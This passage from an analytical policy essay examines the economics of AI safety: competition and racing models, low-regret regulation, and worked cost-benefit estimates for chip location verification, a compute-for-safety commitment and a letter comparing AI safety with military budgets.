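where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b sets the cost of accidents. The provider's safety training is n, the firm's own is k, and ρ, which is below 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's task. The exponent β shows how quickly training reduces accidents.

Tsoy's main result is that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise industry profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. With five firms, products that customers regard as fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, each firm wants about 53% more safety training than would maximise industry profits. Once consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted, the firms invest about 3% too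 little.

The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $1 million of training would save ten firms $150,000 each. If the provider can recover half of those savings through higher fees, it earns $750,000 and has no financial reason to spend the $1 million, although the training would save the firms $1.5 million in total.

The effect of a policy depends on what companies already do:

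- A minimum safety standard changes nothing if the firms already exceed it. A stricter one raises safety, but if it is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.
- Fines for accidents raise investment in safety and lower profits.
- A subsidy works best when it goes to whoever is doing the extra training. If the firms are adding their own, subsidising them raises total safety. If the provider already does so much that they add none, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

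Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. The results apply to accidents common enough for a firm to notice the cost, and do not show that competition would make companies careful about a disaster that has never happened.

### Racing under a shared danger

For catastrophes, most of the recent models point the other way. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories with the technology described above compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each laboratory decides whether one more month of delay is worth it. It accepts the month if the fall in cumulative hazard (for small risks, roughly the fall in the probability of catastrophe) is at least

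N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

1. A common rule delays everyone equally, so nobody loses ground to a rival. The month is worth it if the hazard falls by at least r, which is 0.25% in the baseline.
2. A laboratory that decides for itself counts only a third of the hazard it creates. This triples the required fall to 0.75%.
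3. It also risks losing the prize. With κ at 7.5% and π at one half, this adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

A laboratory therefore refuses many delays that would benefit all three. In the baseline, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If racing carries a 25% chance instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan chose κ to make the model reproduce the assumed racing speed, so the model cannot show that the prize drives real companies.

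If one laboratory alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow somewhat and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Extra safety work also achieves less when speed is not limited. If every laboratory has to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the racing laboratories respond by shifting more compute from customers to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it covers controls and audits but not speed.

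Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources, as a subsidy might, lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more productive developer can widen its lead and push the weaker one to cut corners.

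Firms won't necessarily race, even without a government to stop them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which two evenly matched firms both pause while their AI is only slightly more advanced than safety research can handle. If their AI is already far more advanced than that, they race. Competition can even make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost.

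Liability is a weak remedy for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose only $100 billion, so it has reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its true size. Nobody could sue after an extinction. A common rule is more promising for those harms, provided that it covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones, and that someone can detect cheating.

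### Low-regret policies

A government that is unsure how large the risk is can look for policies it would not much regret if the risk turned out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take this approach for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Their concern is the automation of AI research, and they are not certain that the benefits of slowing it would outweigh the drawbacks. They want any policy to meet five criteria:

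1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

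The third criterion lowers how likely a risk must be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a law on reporting AI incidents costs $100 million a year and brings $60 million of ordinary benefits, such as fewer security breaches. If the severe risk is real, the law also prevents $2 billion of expected harm. If the risk is not real, society loses $40 million, so the law is worth having if the risk has more than a 2% chance of being real. Without the ordinary benefits, the chance would have to be more than 5%.

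However, the $2 billion assumes that the law works. If nobody read the reports, it would prevent nothing.

Critics can also object that the costs of small rules add up and take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Rules that are each cheap could therefore together drive out small companies and concentrate power in the large ones, which the fifth criterion is meant to prevent. Officials could also misuse their access to company secrets, or extend rules meant for a few dangerous activities to the rest of the industry.

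Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress, but would leave this voluntary. They would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and would let companies give some sensitive information only to the government. They also argue that preparing now makes crude laws less likely later, because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

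These safeguards address misuse better than they address the accumulation of rules, because a policy can meet all five criteria and still make the whole package too expensive. Before adding another rule, a legislature could estimate the combined cost for both small and large developers. It could also give each rule an expiry date, so that someone has to show the rule is still worth keeping.

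## Three arguments worked through with numbers

The three arguments below concern a location check on AI chips, a promise to devote a quarter of a laboratory's compute to safety, and a letter comparing AI safety with the military budget. As before, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.3 billion to Americans alive today.

### A location check on AI chips

Suppose an advocate argues that every exported AI chip should have a feature that shows roughly where it is, because the feature would add only $50, or 0.125%, to the price of a $40,000 chip. If manufacturers export five million such chips a year, the feature would cost $250 million a year. The $50 and the five million are invented, but the $40,000 price is realistic. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has endorsed the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips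 to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion in total, or $36,000 to $50,000 each.

The Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act would not necessarily require a location check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March version as letting the Commerce Department choose from about four mechanisms, including on-site audits. The advocate therefore has to show that the location check is better than the other mechanisms, not just better than nothing.

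The check times how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The chip replies using a secret key that proves its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip might be far away or nearby on a slow connection.

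Published estimates of the cost are far below $250 million. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate under $1 million for developing the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That range matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would also need more staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each.

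Together these items cost at most about $16 million in the first year, which is $3.20 a chip if spread over five million chips and $16 a chip if spread over one million. Almost all of this cost is fixed, so a per-chip price is misleading, and exempting some chips would save very little.

Even these estimates are uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald took their figures from earlier work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a much lower figure of under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. That figure probably leaves out a dedicated network of landmarks.

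The Congressional Budget Office's finding that the Act would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate, covers only companies that don't need an export licence but would have to give the government information. The office did not count security features on licensed chips, because the law does not treat the conditions of a licence as mandates. The finding therefore does not show that the total cost to industry would be below the threshold.

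The largest costs may be ones that nobody has estimated. Five million chips at $40,000 each bring in $200 billion. If 1% of those sales went to a foreign rival because buyers distrusted tracked chips, American companies would lose $2 billion in revenue, eight times the invented cost of the feature. They would lose less in profit, and perhaps nothing if other customers were waiting for the same chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the feature could also make chips less secure. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack through such a weakness would add an expected $100 million a year.

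Manufacturers can probably build the feature. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a sponsor of the Act that tracking was feasible. The sponsor has nothing in writing, but Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia is already developing its own location check.

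It is harder to say how much smuggling the feature would stop. It can't detect a chip diverted during shipping until the chip is running in a data centre. Smugglers could delay a chip's replies to hide its location, use unusually fast private lines to make it seem closer, or take over a landmark. Supporters reply that the check doesn't have to be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that delayed replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that a large smuggling operation would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

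To turn this into a fall in risk, suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, 1% of that risk depends on smuggled chips, and the check removes 1% of that part. The last figure is low because a buyer who can't get smuggled chips may rent computing abroad or buy Chinese chips. Multiplying the three gives a fall of one in a million, worth $3.3 billion. At a cost of $250 million, the measure would break even with a fall of about 0.08 in a million, so it passes easily.

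But almost any measure would pass. If $250 million were spent on posters about AI risk for every data centre in the world, and the posters had a 1-in-10,000 chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected reduction would be 0.1 in a million, which is enough to pass. The posters might be just as likely to raise the risk by the same amount, though, which would cancel the benefit. A low break-even figure is useful only when there is evidence that the measure works at all, and that evidence is much better for the location check than for the posters.

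The table varies the cost and the fall in risk tenfold in each direction, and shows the benefit minus the cost.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Cost of $25 million | Cost of $250 million | Cost of $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in a million | $305 million | $80 million | −$2.2 billion |
| 1 in a million | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10 in a million | $33 billion | $33 billion | $31 billion |

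The check stops being cost-effective only if it costs ten times as much as assumed and also works a tenth as well. But these tenfold changes vary only the cost and the size of the benefit, and the check could also do harm. If tracking led foreign buyers to switch to Chinese chips, it might strengthen the industry that export controls are meant to hold back, and the check would then be a bad idea even if it were free.

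The money could instead go to BIS, for which the Trump administration requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. An extra $250 million would increase that request by more than half, or pay for about 1,000 staff at the Congressional Budget Office's cost per employee. If the check costs $16 million, that money would pay for only 66 staff.

More inspectors might not catch more smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro, who allegedly put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to fool inspectors. A replica could not answer a landmark, because it would lack the chip's secret key.

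Another option is to require owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a company has secretly resold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. If officials request 30 chips at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. If each returned chip cost $2,000, an invented figure, testing 1,000 companies would cost $60 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective and suggest combining several methods, so that a suspicious result from one leads to a closer check by another.

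The location check is therefore worth adopting if its cost is anywhere near the published estimates. A cost of $250 million would also be justified if there were no better way to spend that money on catching smugglers. The least reliable estimate is the share of AI risk that the check would remove, because it depends on what buyers in China would do without smuggled chips.

### A quarter of compute for safety

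*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposes that AI companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By ptd's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and an AI that outperforms top human experts would score about 210.

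The proposal doesn't specify whether the 25% is a share of all compute or only of research compute. Gan's starting shares are 5% for safety and 50% for capability research. If the companies together spend $200 billion a year on compute, raising safety to 25% of all compute would take another 20 percentage points, or $40 billion a year. Raising it to 25% of research compute would take only 8.75 points, or $17.5 billion a year. The calculations below use the $40 billion figure.

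ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost "at the lower bound". One of the two sources is a summary of answers from reactor vendors, and ptd directs readers to Hitachi's answer, so the range may not describe nuclear plants in general.

Even if the range is right, it is a poor guide to AI. Engineers work out what a reactor needs to be safe, such as backup cooling and a containment building, and the cost of those things determines safety's share of the budget. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, including $2.5 billion for safety. If everything else doubles in price, safety's share falls from 25% to 14%, but the plant is just as safe. The analogy better supports requiring AI companies to meet a safety standard, whatever share of compute that takes.

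The trigger of 205 points seems to come from comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, "arguably" the most harmful AI attack so far, at about $3–6 billion, linking to Wikipedia for both figures. ptd then assumes that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 adds 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the damage by about 147. The $3–6 billion becomes $440–880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

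A nuclear accident destroys things of value, while a theft mostly transfers them to the thief, so society as a whole may have lost much less than $3–6 billion from the theft. The comparison also leaves out how often such disasters happen. The expected annual loss from a $700 billion disaster is $14 billion if it happens once in 50 years, but $700 billion if it happens every year.

The five-point rule is weaker still, and ptd calls it "heavily simplified and inaccurate". ptd cites Epoch AI, which publishes the index, as observing that five points used to correspond to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by another organisation, METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. ptd adds the assumption that being able to complete longer tasks makes a system more dangerous. But a model that can complete a two-hour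 task isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can complete a one-hour task. It might be no more dangerous, or it might be the first model able to carry out a whole attack alone.

The trigger is sensitive to these inputs. If the damage starts at $4.5 billion, the middle of the range for the Binance hack, a tenfold change in either direction moves the trigger to 189 or 222. A tenfold change in the number of points per doubling moves it to 173 or 533. Companies would have to act almost immediately at 173 and might never have to at 533.

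Judging the 25% figure itself requires an estimate of how much safety compute reduces risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% in the year after the trigger. At Jones's low value for effectiveness, 0.01, each 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. Going from 5% to 25% of compute multiplies safety compute by five, which lowers the risk by about 1.6% of its initial level, or 160 in a million. That reduction is worth about $527 billion and costs $40 billion.

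This calculation supports devoting more compute to safety, but not 25% in particular. The table varies two inputs tenfold. The first is the effectiveness of safety compute, and the second is the value of what all the companies' compute would otherwise produce, which may be much higher than the compute's price. The last column shows the share at which the benefit of another dollar of safety compute equals its cost.

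| Effectiveness | Value of all compute in other uses | Benefit minus cost of going from 5% to 25% | Best share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $200 billion | $487 billion | 100% |
| 0.001 | $200 billion | $13 billion | 16% |
| 0.01 | $2 trillion | $127 billion | 16% |
| 0.001 | $2 trillion | −$347 billion | No increase |

Moving from 5% to 25% passes unless both inputs are ten times less favourable, but the best share ranges from no increase to all of the compute. The 100% figure is plainly wrong, because a company that did only safety research would have no income, and its thousandth safety project would surely achieve less than its first. This result shows how little the formula helps in choosing the right share when nobody has measured effectiveness.

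Research that begins at 205 may also start too late. If the index rises by about 15 points a year, it would go from 205 to 210, the score ptd gives for AI that outperforms top experts, in only four months. That would leave little time for the research to produce results. In Gan's model, the best schedule is the opposite, with the safety share highest early. A company could also have a model above 205 in private use for months before anyone outside could test it.

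The companies could instead concentrate the same compute on the fewer than 1% of tasks that could cause a catastrophe, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes. An extra 20 percentage points would be enough to run 1% of all work with 21 times its normal compute. That might protect against known dangers better than a general research programme, but it would do less to find unknown ones.

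ptd doesn't claim that the 25% is enough, and writes that it "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that would limit capability research to less than 20% of compute. The main argument is political: companies might accept a modest promise with a clear trigger, and the promise could set a precedent for stricter ones. That is a reasonable case for having some target and some trigger. But a company that preferred 15% at 190 points could defend its choice just as well, and would start sooner. The weakest number is the five points per doubling of danger, since almost the whole case for 205 depends on it.

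### AI safety and the military budget

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, addressed to policymakers, compares about $800 billion of American military spending with $0.1 billion spent on AI safety. It argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the risk the military guards against.

The argument has three steps:

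1. Assume that the military risk to a country like the United States is at most equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten.
2. A risk 8,000 times smaller is 0.001%. But the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) put the chance of such an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, the public said 5% and the median AI expert in the same study said 12%.
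3. Someone who thinks there is even a 0.05% chance of coming to agree with an estimate of 2% must already put the risk at 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%. To believe in a smaller risk, they have to be at least 99.95% sure that they won't change their mind.

The arithmetic is correct, but the two budgets don't cover the same thing. The $800 billion is a rounded figure for the United States in 2024, while the $0.1 billion is the low end of a 2023 estimate for the whole world. American military spending has since risen towards $1 trillion a year. If we use that figure, the ratio depends mostly on which AI safety budget we compare it with.

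| AI safety spending | Amount per year | Military spending of $1 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The US government's AI testing institute | $10 million | 100,000 |
| The letter's figure | $100 million | 10,000 |
| Western philanthropy, low estimate | $250 million | 4,000 |
| Western philanthropy, high estimate | $600 million | 1,700 |

The testing institute's budget is the most relevant one in the table for an argument about the American government's priorities, although it excludes federal research grants. Using that budget makes the gap more than ten times as large as the one in the letter.

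Commenters on the letter objected that a ratio between two risks doesn't determine the right ratio between two budgets. A government should compare what the next dollar would achieve in each. Suppose a 1% rise in spending on a danger lowers the risk, R, by e% of its level. If the budget is x, another dollar then lowers the risk by e × R / x. With equally bad catastrophes, the best division makes this the same for AI and the military:

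AI budget / military budget = (e for AI × AI risk) / (e for the military × military risk)

If e is the same for both, the budgets should have the same ratio as the risks, which is the letter's rule. A footnote to the letter treats the effect of extra spending as similar for both. The author defends this by arguing that nobody knows enough to call AI risk unsolvable. If spending on AI safety has a 50% chance of working as well as military spending and a 50% chance of doing nothing, it is still half as effective on average.

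Taken literally, the rule implies that the United States should spend about $266 billion a year on AI safety, given the superforecasters' 2.13% AI risk, a military risk of 8% and a military budget of $1 trillion. That would be $242 million for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety full-time in 2025. The table shows how the sum changes if the AI risk, the relative effectiveness of AI safety spending, or both are ten times lower.

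| AI risk | Equal effectiveness | AI safety spending one-tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13% | $266 billion | $27 billion |
| 0.213% | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

Even the lowest of these is more than four times the high estimate for Western philanthropy and 270 times the testing institute's budget. For anyone who accepts the letter's assumptions, spending therefore still looks low after tenfold changes. But the recommended sum varies a hundredfold across those changes, so the letter can't show how much to spend.

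The military budget is also a doubtful guide to what a government believes about risk. One commenter pointed out that military spending also preserves the status quo, rewards constituents and makes politicians look good. No single person chooses the whole budget, and much of it continues from year to year because it is hard to change. If some military spending is wasteful, matching it with AI safety spending would repeat the waste, and a government could become more consistent by cutting the military budget instead.

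Another commenter asked what the money would buy. The author admitted not knowing, but asked readers to imagine a country whose enemies have invented drone swarms that defeat every known defence. The country would not cut its military budget just because its experts disagreed about what to do. This is a good argument against giving up, and it supports funding many small experiments, but it doesn't support spending $266 billion before any of them has worked. The analogy is also imperfect because a country at war already has factories, engineers and soldiers to redirect.

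When pressed, the author suggested several uses: better security at AI companies, grants to universities, public education and a reserve for emergencies. Security could use a lot of money without needing many more alignment researchers. The reserve could compensate workers and businesses if a government had to shut down AI systems they relied on. The reserve also avoids the shortage of good projects, because the government would spend the money only when needed.

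A commenter also worried that the money might speed up AI development. The author replied that an extra $1 billion each for alignment and capabilities would multiply alignment funding several times but raise capabilities funding, which the author puts at $200–600 billion, by less than 1%. If returns are logarithmic, the capabilities spending would have to matter at least 480 times as much as the alignment spending for the combination to do harm. This is reassuring if the money labelled as alignment goes to alignment, but much less so if companies use it to make their products more capable.

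A smaller proposal, for an additional $1 billion in AI safety funding, would be easier to defend. At $10 million per life, the deaths of one in ten Americans would be a loss of $330 trillion, so the $1 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by three in a million. If that chance is 2.13%, the spending has to reduce it by about one part in 7,000. Taking the $1 billion from a $1 trillion military budget would cut that budget by 0.1%. The government would still need a list of projects, but it could start with only as many as the available people can handle and add more if the early results were good.

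The letter shows that many people's stated estimates of AI risk are hard to reconcile with how little governments spend on reducing it. Its weakest number is the assumed effectiveness of AI safety spending relative to military spending. The superforecasters' estimate is consistent with the testing institute's $10 million only if a given percentage increase in AI safety spending is about 27,000 times less effective than the same percentage increase in military spending. Few people would defend a number that extreme, but until someone shows what the money would buy, a government could reasonably believe that AI safety spending is ten or a hundred times less effective.
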